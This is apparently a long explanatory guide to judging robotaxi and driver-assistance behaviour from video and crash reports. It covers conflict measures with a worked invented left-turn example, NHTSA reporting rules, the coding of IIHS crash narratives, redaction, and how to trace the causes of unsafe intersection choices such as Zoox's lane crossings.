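If two cars' paths cross, the analyst first works out when each car will enter and leave the patch of road they share. If both cars will be there at the same time, the time to collision is the later car's distance from the patch divided by its speed. If one will leave before the other arrives, the time to collision is undefined. The value changes from frame to frame, so analysts usually report the lowest. In FHWA's diagram of a crossing conflict, the lowest value comes after the second driver has started to brake.

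**Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it:

post-encroachment time = (frame when the second enters − frame when the first leaves) / frame rate

*hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, calculates it this way for lane changes, using 5-foot-long patches of road and ten frames a second.

**Required deceleration** is the steady braking a road user needs in order to avoid a collision. To stop before reaching an obstacle:

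required deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

If the obstacle is a slower car ahead, the closing speed replaces the speed and the gap replaces the distance.

Time to collision can mislead because it assumes that nobody will change speed or direction. A car slowing normally for a stop sign can therefore appear to be about to hit cross traffic. *FLUID* (2025), a dataset of drone recordings at urban junctions, needed a second test to remove apparent conflicts that were physically impossible, such as those between vehicles with a barrier between them. Time to collision also misses a car that crosses just in front of another, since the two were never going to be in the same place at once.

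Post-encroachment time covers that case, but it doesn't account for speed. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash also arrives later, which increases the measured time and makes the encounter look safer. Required deceleration depends heavily on the moment the analyst chooses to calculate it. It also leaves out the driver's response time, during which the vehicle can cover much of the available distance.

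Researchers often treat a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a conflict. A conflict map in *Ozone* (2026), a platform that pools traffic recordings, uses a cut-off of 2 seconds. Cut-offs for post-encroachment time range from about 1 to 5 seconds. A common cut-off for required deceleration is about 3.4 metres per second squared, which American road designers treat as comfortable for most drivers. Danger changes gradually around these values, so reports should give the measured value alongside the cut-off.

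### Whether close encounters predict crashes

FHWA simulated morning traffic at 83 junctions in British Columbia and compared the number of simulated conflicts with real crash records. According to a presentation by VTTI, Virginia Tech's transportation institute, the rank correlation between hourly conflicts and yearly crashes was 0.46, and for rear-end conflicts and crashes it was 0.47. A value of 1 would mean that the junctions ranked in the same order by conflicts as by crashes, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

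This moderate correlation is good enough to help a city decide which junctions to inspect first. The U.S. Department of Transportation considers such measures most promising for comparing the safety of different roads. The correlation gives much less support for judging a driver. It describes junctions and came from simulated conflicts, so it cannot give the probability that a particular turn would have ended in a crash.

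### An invented left turn

In this invented case, a robotaxi turns left across oncoming traffic at a junction. Both directions have an ordinary green light, so the robotaxi must give way. A camera on a building records the turn at 30 frames a second.

Just before the robotaxi enters the oncoming lane, the approaching car covers one 40-foot lane-marking cycle in 20 frames. At 30 frames per second, that takes two-thirds of a second, so the car is traveling at 60 feet per second, or about 41 mph. If the count could be off by one frame either way, the speed is between 39 and 43 mph. A one-foot error in the marking distance would widen the range to about 38 to 44 mph.

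The analyst numbers the frames from the moment the robotaxi's front enters the oncoming car's path.

| Frame | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi enters the shared patch of road; the oncoming car is 40 metres from it |
| 30 | The back of the robotaxi leaves the patch |
| 66 | The oncoming car enters the patch |

The oncoming car covers the last 40 metres in 66 frames, which is again about 41 mph, so its driver did not brake noticeably.

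| Measure | Value | Range | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | None | | The two cars were not on course to collide |
| Post-encroachment time | 1.2 seconds | 1.13 to 1.27 seconds | One frame at each end |
| Required deceleration at 40 metres | 4.2 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.0 m/s² | The range of speeds, and 3 metres of error in the distance |

A program that searched only for short times to collision would have missed this turn. The cars passed through the same place 1.2 seconds apart, a post-encroachment time that many researchers would count as close.

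The required deceleration measures how hard the oncoming driver would have had to brake if the robotaxi had stopped across the lane, for example because a pedestrian stepped onto the far crossing. A driver who braked from frame 0 would have needed 4.2 metres per second squared. A driver who took one second to respond would have had less than 22 metres left and needed 7.7 metres per second squared, but the National Safety Council's figure for dry-road friction allows only about 6.9. To stop in time at 6.9, the driver would have had to start braking within about 0.9 seconds, or between 0.7 and 1 second given the uncertainty in the speed.

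These measurements support the criticism that the robotaxi chose a gap that was safe only if it cleared the lane without delay or the other driver responded very quickly. A defensive driver tries not to depend on either. It would be wrong to say that the cars nearly collided, because at their actual speeds they were never going to. To show that most careful drivers would have waited, the analyst would still need to record which gaps such drivers accept at the same junction.

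The measurements also don't show whether the oncoming driver was speeding. If the limit was 40 mph, the range includes speeds above and below it. Every number would be the same if the robotaxi had had a green arrow, in which case the oncoming driver would have been running a red light.

Now suppose the oncoming driver had braked at 3 metres per second squared from frame 0. The car would have arrived later, and the post-encroachment time would have risen to about 1.9 seconds. The encounter would have looked safer by that measure, even though the robotaxi made the same choice and the other driver had to brake. An analyst should therefore check for braking before quoting a post-encroachment time.

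### What distorts a clip

A wide-angle lens makes distant cars look smaller and farther away, so a gap filmed from inside the cabin may look larger than it was. Zooming in from far away makes the cars look closer together. Wide-angle lenses also bend straight lines. Software can correct this if the analyst marks a kerb or lane line that should be straight. The correction has to be done before any measurement that relies on the picture's geometry.

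Frame rates cause errors that are harder to see. Phones and security cameras often vary the interval between frames, and the rate listed for the file may be only an average. If the analyst of the invented turn assumed 30 frames a second but that stretch ran at 24, the oncoming car was going about 33 mph instead of 41. The original file usually holds a presentation timestamp for each frame, and Iuliani and colleagues recommend both using and checking these times. Some of the security cameras in their test recorded only five frames a second. At that rate, a car going 41 mph moves 12 feet between frames. Exporting such a recording at 30 frames a second only adds duplicate frames.

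Trimming a video can remove the approach, the part of an encounter that matters most for defensive driving. In *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025), most clips last about 40 seconds, and the collision or near-collision usually comes around the middle. The accident comes an average of 1.6 seconds after the point marked for an alert, and at most 4.5 seconds after it. A clip that starts two seconds before impact could contain a whole typical emergency and show almost nothing of the approach. Cropping the frame can also remove a traffic light or pedestrian that would explain why the vehicle stopped.

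Some encounters happen only because someone is filming. In the 2019 video, the person with the camera had driven up beside the minivan in the oncoming lane. The blogger accepted that the van's turn would have been fine for a human who knew the other driver only wanted to film, but the van could not determine that. Such an encounter can still show how a vehicle handles odd behaviour, but it is poor evidence of how the vehicle handles ordinary traffic.

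Video made or altered by generative AI is a more basic problem, because the encounter may never have happened. Measurement helps a little in detecting it. Lane markings should keep their spacing as the camera moves, and a car that appears to hold its speed should take about the same number of frames to pass each one. A clip that fails these tests may be fake, or someone may have edited it or changed its speed. Passing proves little, since a good fake could pass too. An independent second recording, or confirmation of the event from the company or the city, is much stronger evidence.

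### Knowing how it ended

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When someone judges a traffic video, this bias can make a reasonable choice look reckless because a crash followed. A related error can make a reckless choice look acceptable because nothing happened. In the invented turn, the robotaxi committed at frame 0. A pedestrian stepping onto the far crossing after that affects how good the decision was only if the robotaxi could already have seen the pedestrian approaching.

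Video titles and soundtracks also bias reviewers. Someone who clicks on a video titled "Passengers Panic" and hears shouting has formed an opinion before the turn begins. Reviewers should watch with the sound off and without seeing the title or comments.

Splitting reviewers at random into two equal groups makes it possible to estimate how much the ending affects their verdict. One group watches the clip up to frame 0, the other watches the whole clip, and both say whether they would have gone. Suppose four in ten people in the first group would have waited, compared with eight in ten in the second. If the groups are large enough, the difference comes from seeing what happened next, and the first group's answer is the better guide to the choice. The person taking the measurements may also be tempted to pick the frame that makes the gap look smallest, so a second person should mark the frames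 without seeing the first person's numbers.

### Programs that find conflicts automatically

One clip can be measured by hand, but months of traffic-camera footage would take too long to watch. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that searches long recordings for a kind of conflict described in ordinary language. The system scans for likely moments, then checks each one against the road users' paths, their movement and any visible response. It doesn't count two vehicles being close together as enough evidence of a conflict, so it rejects ordinary dense traffic.

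The test used 60 hours of video from five junctions in Bellevue, Washington, and 36 hours from three in New York. People had marked 119 conflicts in the Bellevue recordings and 1,008 in the New York ones.

| Result | Bellevue | New York |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for finding conflicts | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| F1 score for a conventional method that scores every path | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Correct pair of road users | 85% | 81% |
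| Whole record correct | 78% | 73% |
| Share of video inspected | 8.7% | 11.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the system finds, and a perfect system would score 1. A record counts as correct only if it has the right time, road users, location, type of conflict and main response. About a quarter of the records therefore contained an error, so a person should check each record before using it against a company or a driver. The test was also easier because every question in the main evaluation was about a conflict that people had already found, so the system never faced a question whose right answer was "none".

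Fixed cameras need to be calibrated only once. Even so, *PRISA* (2026), which uses roadside lidar, describes the raw output of roadside sensors as noisy, fragmented and incomplete. *Enhancing Road Safety Through Multi-Camera Image Segmentation with Post-Encroachment Time Analysis* (Ray Chaudhuri, Jahangiri and Paolini, 2025) combines four cameras at a junction in Chula Vista, California. With a single overhead camera, the road hidden behind a vehicle looks occupied, and overlapping views reduce that error.

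Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues' map of the junction has squares only 3.3 centimetres wide, but their system processed just 2.68 frames a second. A car doing 41 mph travels almost 7 metres between frames, so the map looks much more precise than the timing behind it. They also use "post-encroachment time" for the average time that a spot stays empty between vehicles. This average includes cars following each other through a green light, so it isn't comparable with the 1.2 seconds in the invented turn.

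Careful calibration can make video very accurate. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) checked vehicle tracks against 40 known points along 2.2 kilometres of road in 8K video. The video was accurate to about a thirtieth of a second and 0.3 metres, and the errors in average speed in the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.06 metres per second, or 0.14 mph. A sudden stop would be harder to measure than these averages, which cover whole tracks.

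Closing speeds are hard to measure with a single camera in a moving car. Zhai and colleagues estimate time to collision from dashcam video by using one program to identify each vehicle and another to estimate its distance, then comparing the distances in successive frames. At 30 frames a second, a car closing at 41 mph gets about 0.6 metres nearer in each frame. If the car is 40 metres away, a 1% error in one of the distances is 0.4 metres, which changes the calculated closing speed by about two-thirds. Averaging over several frames reduces the error but makes sudden changes in speed harder to detect.

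Zhai and colleagues also went through the clips frame by frame and found that the cars in crashes began evasive action an average of 1.07 seconds before impact. In most near misses, they began 1 to 3 seconds before the collision would have happened, which the paper describes as slightly faster than human reaction times. The two aren't comparable, because reaction time is measured from when the hazard becomes visible, while these times are measured back from the impact. A car that begins braking one second before a crash may have responded instantly to someone running out, or it may have taken five seconds to respond to a stationary truck.

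### What no camera outside the system records

Even a sharp, complete and genuine recording leaves out most of what happened inside the vehicle's software.

- Video does not show what the system detected or predicted. A vehicle that expected the oncoming car to slow down and a vehicle that failed to notice it could make exactly the same turn.
- Remote assistance leaves no visible trace. One commenter on the 2019 video had monitored delivery robots and doubted that a remote operator could have responded so quickly. The blogger replied that the van might have asked for help and then gone ahead without waiting for it. Waymo had not said which was true.
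- In a Level 2 car, the driver may have pressed the accelerator or turned the wheel out of the camera's view.
- The other driver may have been looking at the robotaxi and ready to brake, or looking at a phone. A car that holds its speed looks the same either way.
- Road users outside the picture or behind another vehicle are missing from any measurement. Khalili and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover a conflict that heavy occlusion or poor light has hidden.

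A viral clip also cannot show how often the vehicle makes the same choice, because people rarely post the turns that go well. The vehicle's logs may contain the answers to several of the other questions, but the public sees the logs only when the company or an investigator releases them.

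## Reading crash reports, investigation files and company statements

Written reports can supply facts that a bystander's video doesn't show, such as whether the automation was on. But the writer chooses what to include, and often works for the company whose vehicle crashed. In the United States, the main documents come from the companies and two federal bodies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

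| Document | Who writes it | What prompts it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order (SGO) report | The company | A crash that meets NHTSA's criteria | Near misses, total mileage, most of the approach |
| California collision report (form OL 316) | The company | A collision involving a test vehicle | What the software detected or predicted |
| California disengagement report | The company | The automation failing in a test, or a test driver having to take over | What would have happened without the takeover |
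| NHTSA investigation opening | NHTSA | A suspected safety defect | Any finding that the defect exists |
| Recall filing | The manufacturer | A decision that its product has a safety defect | Independent proof that the remedy works |
| Recall query | NHTSA | Doubt about whether an earlier recall fixed the defect | An answer, until NHTSA closes the query |
| NTSB preliminary report | NTSB | The first weeks of an investigation | The cause |
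| NTSB final report | NTSB | The end of the investigation, often a year or more later | Legal liability |

### What companies must tell NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automation. The current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

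A company has five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) if any of these things happened:

- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An air bag deployed.
- A vehicle needed towing.

Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company reports a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. For Level 2 cars, the five-day rule applies, except that towing is not a criterion, and there is no monthly report.

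The definition of a crash doesn't require the automated vehicle to touch anything. If a robotaxi turns across traffic and an oncoming driver swerves into a parked car, the company may have to report it because the robotaxi contributed to the impact or someone alleges that it did. But if the oncoming driver brakes hard and stops in time, the company has nothing to report. The hypothetical left turn measured earlier from video, with its 1.2-second gap, would not appear in the data.

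Companies must report allegations before checking them, so first reports often contain gaps. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* data page, a company must send an update if it receives new information but does not have to look for any. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

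Reports on Level 2 cars are less complete. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one that waits for complaints, even if its cars crash no more often.

When NHTSA consulted on the order in 2026, several organisations asked it to collect more information. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA left the order unchanged. It declined to require companies to report near misses, fleet mileage or detailed signal timing, or to require independent verification, mainly because of the burden on companies and the delay that verification would cause. It regards the order as an early-warning system and can demand more detail once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, but it gives outsiders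 little information about a vehicle's choices before a crash. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for these requirements.

The agency estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare, with an engineer spending one hour and an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager spending 20 minutes each. A lawyer has therefore probably seen the narrative.

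### Why old and new counts don't match

Before June 2025, companies operating ADS vehicles had to report almost any contact. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says that under the new order they no longer have to report, for example, a crash in which another car hits a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no towing or hospital treatment.

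Suppose a fleet has 100 collisions in the six months before the change and 100 in the six months after it, and 40 in each period are minor bumps of this kind. The company files 100 reports for the first period and 60 for the second. Its reported crashes fall by 40%, although its vehicles drive exactly as they did before.

The new reporting limits could have a large effect. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles reported under the older rules. The automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of them, and the researchers judged 368 of those too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. NHTSA says it designed the new limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary one.

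The old rules also produced more duplicates. General Motors owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both filed a report on each Cruise crash. Under the current order, only one company normally has to report a crash, unless another has different information. NHTSA now keeps data from before June 16, 2025 in a separate archive, and a trend drawn across the two files would mostly reflect changes in the reporting rules. It is safer to compare only ADS crashes in which an air bag deployed, a vehicle was towed or someone was taken to hospital, since both versions of the rules cover those.

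### State reports and federal investigations

California has collected its own reports since 2014. According to Teoh and colleagues, companies testing Level 4 vehicles there had to file form OL 316 for any injury or property damage, so the forms include scrapes that human drivers would not usually report. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed changes to its reporting rules in 2025, so readers should check which rules were in force on the date of a crash before treating a missing report as evidence.

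A vehicle recorded as manually driven at impact may have been driving itself moments earlier. In one California report, Waymo (2024) describes a test driver who switched to manual driving immediately before an oncoming SUV hit the vehicle. The report accurately records that the ADS was not engaged at impact, but filtering the data for "engaged at impact" would exclude a crash in which the software may have chosen the vehicle's speed and position until the last moment. The SGO's 30-second window exists partly for such cases, and Teoh and colleagues counted crashes as automated when a human took over only to avoid an imminent collision.

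Disengagement reports look more useful for judging defensive driving, because they can include dangerous choices that a test driver corrected. But they are hard to compare between companies, because cautious test drivers take over early and record disengagements that might not have happened if they had waited to see what the software would do.

Federal investigations can cover incidents that are missing from crash reports. NHTSA's *Investigation PE24016* concerned Waymo vehicles that hit gates, chains and parked cars, or appeared to disobey traffic controls. Waymo had reported collisions under the SGO, but NHTSA learned of other incidents from public reports, including vehicles driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby. Some of the clearest evidence of poor choices came from outside the crash data, because a vehicle can drive on the wrong side of the road without hitting anything.

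"PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. When NHTSA opens one, it writes that a vehicle "potentially violated" a law or "appeared" to ignore a signal, and people who quote the agency should keep those words. NHTSA may then close the case, move to a more detailed engineering analysis or seek a recall. A recall filing is stronger evidence that a problem existed, because the manufacturer has told the regulator that its product has a safety defect. For an automated vehicle, the remedy is often a software update, and the filing includes the company's description of what the update changes. If similar incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query.

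### How three researchers coded 736 crashes

Teoh and colleagues' July 2026 preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a good model for turning company narratives into data. The study began with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicate filings left 977 separate incidents.

They then excluded 239 incidents for one or more reasons. Some happened off public roads (88), some involved a vehicle that a human was driving manually (107), and some were not really crashes (76), such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 incidents.

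For each of these, the three researchers coded the crash type, whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They asked readers of the narrative to imagine a car without expensive sensors or a company's name on its side. A light bump can break a robotaxi's sensor and disable the vehicle, so that it has to be towed, when an ordinary car would have driven away.

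Drivers fail to report many crashes that they should, so comparing every robotaxi crash above the legal damage threshold with police records would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Asking what a reasonable person would actually have done accounts for both the threshold and drivers' reporting habits. The coders used the answer that two of the three agreed on, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

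| Would a reasonable person have reported it? | Crashes | Share with police involvement noted in the SGO data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 68% |
| Maybe | 79 | 42% |
| No | 577 | 16% |

The last column is a useful check on the coding, because police involvement rises with the coders' confidence. The researchers combined "yes" and "maybe" cases in their headline figure of 22% possibly reportable, to avoid favouring the automated vehicles. Counting only the "yes" cases would have halved the figure to 11%.

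They acknowledge that the coding is subjective and that the narratives often lack detail. A phrase such as "minor damage" can mean many things. Their later comparison of crash rates covers only Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. They also doubt that anyone can keep reading every narrative as fleets grow.

A purely statistical approach can cover more reports but can hide errors. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, used software to find patterns in 2,703 records. They removed duplicates by report number, which would miss cases where two companies reported the same crash under different numbers. They also filled in missing numerical values with the most common value. If a company leaves out its vehicle's speed, this method fills one in, and the analyst can no longer tell that the speed was never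 reported.

The IIHS coding records which vehicle struck the other separately from which contributed most to the crash, though it does not score a vehicle's earlier choices. Among the possibly reportable front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other one in about 6%, but the coders considered it the likely main contributor in 13%. In some of these crashes, then, they considered the automated vehicle the likely main contributor even though another vehicle had run into it.

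### One rear-end crash, line by line

A Waymo report from December 2025 shows how difficult that judgement can be. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13371* reproduces the SGO record on an independent website.

| Reported | What a coder can record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:16 am, Los Angeles, cloudy; day and street names redacted | Morning, no rain mentioned | The location, and so the junction's layout and signal timing |
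| The Waymo was in the right lane and went straight through on a yellow light | It chose to continue | Its speed, and how far away it was when the light changed |
| Inside the junction, it began slowing beside a traffic island for a red light ahead | The Waymo is the first vehicle reported to have changed speed | When the red light became visible, and how hard the Waymo braked |
| A car directly behind hit the Waymo's rear | Who struck whom | The gap, the other car's speed, and whether its driver braked |
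| The Level 4 system was on; driver or operator type "None" | The software was driving | Whether a remote agent gave advice |
| No reported injury; a tow truck took the other car | Why the report was due within five days | How severe the impact was |
| Waymo's speed: 3 mph | It had almost stopped | Its speed before it began to slow |

The "None" in the fifth row means that nobody was responsible for any part of the driving task. It does not rule out remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues found the same entry throughout the records of Waymo's driverless crashes, although the company is known to use it.

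The speed field is the easiest to misread. The Waymo's 3 mph was its speed at the end of the slowing, so the figure can sound cautious even if the car braked hard. If the car had been doing 25 mph, slowing to 3 mph over 30 metres would have taken gentle braking of about 2 metres per second squared. Over 12 metres, it would have taken about 5, well above the comfortable 3.4. The narrative and the reported speed would fit both cases.

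The most important missing detail is whether the next light was already red and visible when the Waymo approached the yellow light. If it was, a cautious driver would have known that continuing meant stopping almost at once, in a place where the driver behind might expect everyone to clear the junction. Stopping at the yellow light, or slowing earlier, might have been better. But the Waymo may have been too close to stop there without braking hard, which would also have been risky with a car right behind. If the next light changed only after the Waymo had entered the junction, there may have been nothing wrong with continuing.

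The other car's front "made contact with" the Waymo's rear, and a driver who hits the vehicle ahead usually bears much of the legal fault. But the statement doesn't establish whether the Waymo's braking was sensible, so the right code for the earlier choice is "cannot tell". Video from the Waymo and the city's signal records could probably settle it.

A database that records only "rear-ended" doesn't distinguish crashes a defensive driver might have avoided from those they probably couldn't. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* from Daly City in August 2025 describes a Waymo that was already waiting at a red light when a car ran into it at 2:29 am. On the facts given, a defensive driver could have done little differently. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* from San Francisco that November, the Waymo stopped in its lane before a pick-up because another car was reversing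 at the kerb where it was going to pull over. Yielding was reasonable, but a reviewer would want to know how long the Waymo had been blocking the lane and whether it could have picked up the passenger somewhere else.

Copies on other websites help in finding cases, but a coder should check the final text against NHTSA's own file. The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, gives two different SGO report numbers for a single Los Angeles crash from September 2026. At least one is presumably wrong or belongs to another crash.

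### "Suddenly", "immediately" and "unavoidable"

Companies' public statements contain more persuasive language than SGO narratives. After the collision with the child in Santa Monica, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) said that the pedestrian "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind a tall SUV and that the technology "immediately detected" the person as they began to emerge.

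The NTSB's account starts a few seconds earlier. The child got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle in a queue, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the SUV. The two accounts are compatible, and both have the Waymo travelling at about 17 mph. But the queue and the opening door are possible warning signs, and a reader who starts with the word "suddenly" might not ask about them.

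It helps to replace each of these words with a question that has a measurable answer.

- **"Suddenly"**: How long was the person, or any sign that a person might appear, in view before the conflict?
- **"Immediately"**: How many milliseconds passed between the first visible evidence and the start of braking?
- **"Unavoidable"**: From what moment, and at what speed?
- **"At a high rate of speed"**: What was the speed, and how did the company measure it?

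These words aren't evidence of dishonesty. People do step out suddenly, and a company may write "suddenly" because it is accurate. "Made contact with" is even weaker evidence of spin, since Waymo uses it routinely in its SGO narratives, including those where its vehicle was plainly stationary.

### Redaction and the case for confidentiality

A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of an SGO report as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the company designed it to drive), and the narrative. To protect words in the narrative, the company must put brackets around them and send NHTSA a separate letter supporting the claim.

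The label on a redaction shows what kind of information is missing. According to NHTSA's guide to the data fields, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a label mentioning confidential business information means the company has claimed confidentiality, but NHTSA hasn't necessarily accepted the claim. NHTSA also removes personal information, sometimes replacing it with "XXX". The day and street names missing from the Los Angeles report appear to have been removed as personal information, so their absence doesn't suggest that Waymo was hiding a trade secret.

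There are good reasons for some secrecy. Passengers and injured people have a right to privacy. A detailed explanation of how a vehicle ranks its options could help a competitor, and engineers may write more frankly to a regulator if they know that some of what they write will stay confidential. Federal law also prohibits NHTSA from releasing information properly claimed as confidential, even to state governments, before its chief counsel rules on the claim.

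These reasons do not justify removing a whole narrative. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had redacted theirs entirely. A person on the pavement could have seen the vehicle's approach speed, the colour of the light and the distance to the car behind. NHTSA uses a similar argument for publishing most other fields, since the police already make that kind of information public. A sensible compromise would let companies withhold how the software reached its decision but require them to publish what the vehicle did. Teoh and colleagues recommend a ban on complete redaction, which would be a first step towards this.

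### What Cruise left out

An unredacted report can still be incomplete. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed in a consent order to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. That November, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine.

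The omission was serious because it concerned the decision most clearly attributable to the software. The other driver caused the first impact, and the robotaxi had very little time to respond to a person thrown in front of it. But the robotaxi had already stopped when its software made the separate decision to pull over. Someone who coded only the first reports could have concluded that the robotaxi was an unlucky second party and never learned that it had pulled over.

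The vehicle's video showed the dragging, and emergency crews or witnesses might also have given an account independent of Cruise. NHTSA says it compares SGO reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints for this reason. One case cannot show how often companies leave out important facts, and the penalties give them a strong reason not to. But a coder who has only the company's account should say so beside the verdict, especially when the verdict favours the company.

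### A short coding form

Two people should complete the form separately, then compare answers. If possible, a third person should cover up the company's name before they start. They can enter "missing" in any row, which is usually better than guessing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Type, author, date, report number and version |
| Reporting rule | Why the company had to report it, and whether the crash came before or after June 16, 2025 |
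| Automation | On at impact, switched off shortly before, or off; any known remote advice |
| First change | Which road user first changed speed or path |
| Warning signs | What was visible, and how many seconds before the conflict |
| Approach | The vehicle's speed and position before it began to respond, not at impact |
| Response | When it braked or steered, and how hard |
| Contact | Who struck whom, and anything the vehicle did afterwards |
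| Gaps | Redacted words, their label, and important facts nobody reported |
| Second source | Video, police report, signal records or another witness, and any disagreement |
| Legal fault | Vehicle, other party, shared or cannot tell |
| Reaction | Good, poor or cannot tell, with the reference driver named |
| Earlier choice | Good, poor or cannot tell, with the one fact most likely to change the answer |

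## Unsafe choices at intersections and how to trace their cause

A coding form can record that a vehicle chose badly but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. Training the software on more queues can help if it mistook waiting cars for parked ones, but not if it recognised the queue and pulled out anyway. Intersections are good places to study causes because a vehicle there has to read signals, predict what other drivers will do and commit to a gap within a few seconds.

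### Working back from the mistake

The analyst first writes down the mistake as an action with a time, for example "entered the junction two seconds after the light turned red". The analyst then lists every possible cause and works out what each would have made the vehicle do just before and after the mistake, crossing off only the causes that the observations contradict.

| Possible cause | What an observer might see | Record that would settle it |
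|---|---|---|
| Not seen | No change in speed or path until very late | When the sensors first detected the object |
| Misclassified | A response that would suit something else, such as overtaking a queue as if it were parked | The label the software gave the object at each moment |
| Wrong prediction | Driving that would have been fine if the other driver had acted differently, then a sudden correction | The predicted paths and their probabilities |
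| Poor choice | Slowing for the hazard, then going although nothing has changed | The options the software compared and their scores |
| Wrong map or route | The same mistake at the same place on different days | The map version, and any conflict with the sensors |
| Bad remote advice | A pause of several seconds, then movement for no visible reason | The question, the answer and the time of each |

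In a Level 2 car, the driver's own hands and feet are a seventh possibility.

If a vehicle slows as it approaches a pedestrian and then drives on, it probably detected the pedestrian, so a detection failure is a less likely cause. This isn't conclusive, because the vehicle may have slowed for a bend, or detected the pedestrian and then lost them behind a van. Footage of similar vehicles passing the same spot when nobody is there would help show whether they slow there anyway. Causes can also combine, as when an out-of-date map makes a badly placed signal harder to interpret.

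A video from the Bay Area shows how much this method can establish without logs. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a Waymo vehicle with a green turn arrow at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. After a few seconds, the vehicle moved slowly into the junction towards fast-moving traffic. An officer walked up to it, and it reversed.

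BroBible suggests that the passing cars may have hidden the officers. That could explain why the vehicle didn't obey the officers, but the cars were in plain view, and a cautious driver doesn't enter on a green arrow while traffic is still coming through. The slow approach suggests that the software had detected the cars. It may have predicted that they would stop for their red light, or it may have been edging forward while planning to wait. It may also have detected the officers but classified them as ordinary pedestrians. The pause at the start would be consistent with a request to remote assistance. At least four explanations remain possible, and each would require a different fix.

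None of the bystander or passenger videos discussed below is enough by itself to identify a single cause. Where the cause is fairly clear, the company found it in its own data and told a regulator or city officials.

### One visible fault, several causes

Zoox found that a single kind of mistake by its Level 4 robotaxis had several causes. On August 26, 2025, one robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its field data and by December 5 had found 62 times when a vehicle had unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near an intersection.

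In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox attributes the crossings to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. These causes roughly match misclassification, wrong route and poor choice in the table, but in each case a bystander would see only a robotaxi on the wrong side of the line.

The software's attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic sometimes put the vehicle in front of oncoming cars. A cautious driver avoids this by waiting before the junction until there is room on the far side.

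Zoox released an update on November 7 that dealt with only some of the crossings, and a second on December 19. It filed the recall on December 22, covering the software in 332 vehicles, and reported no collisions from the defect. Zoox considers the recall complete, meaning that every vehicle on public roads has the new software, not that anyone outside Zoox has checked whether the crossings stopped. In its filing, Zoox didn't report how many of the 62 crossings came from each cause.

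Sometimes a company's explanation covers only part of what the vehicle did. In an older San Francisco case, a Waymo overtook a group of people on electric scooters and unicycles and stayed in the opposing lane for about 30 seconds. Waymo said the vehicle had recognised a risk of someone falling and had carefully moved into a free lane to pass, but had stayed there "longer than necessary". But heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* notes that the video shows several cars coming towards it. Waymo's explanation might justify pulling out, but it doesn't explain why the vehicle stayed out for almost two blocks. That was a separate choice and may have had a different cause.

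### Left turns across fast traffic

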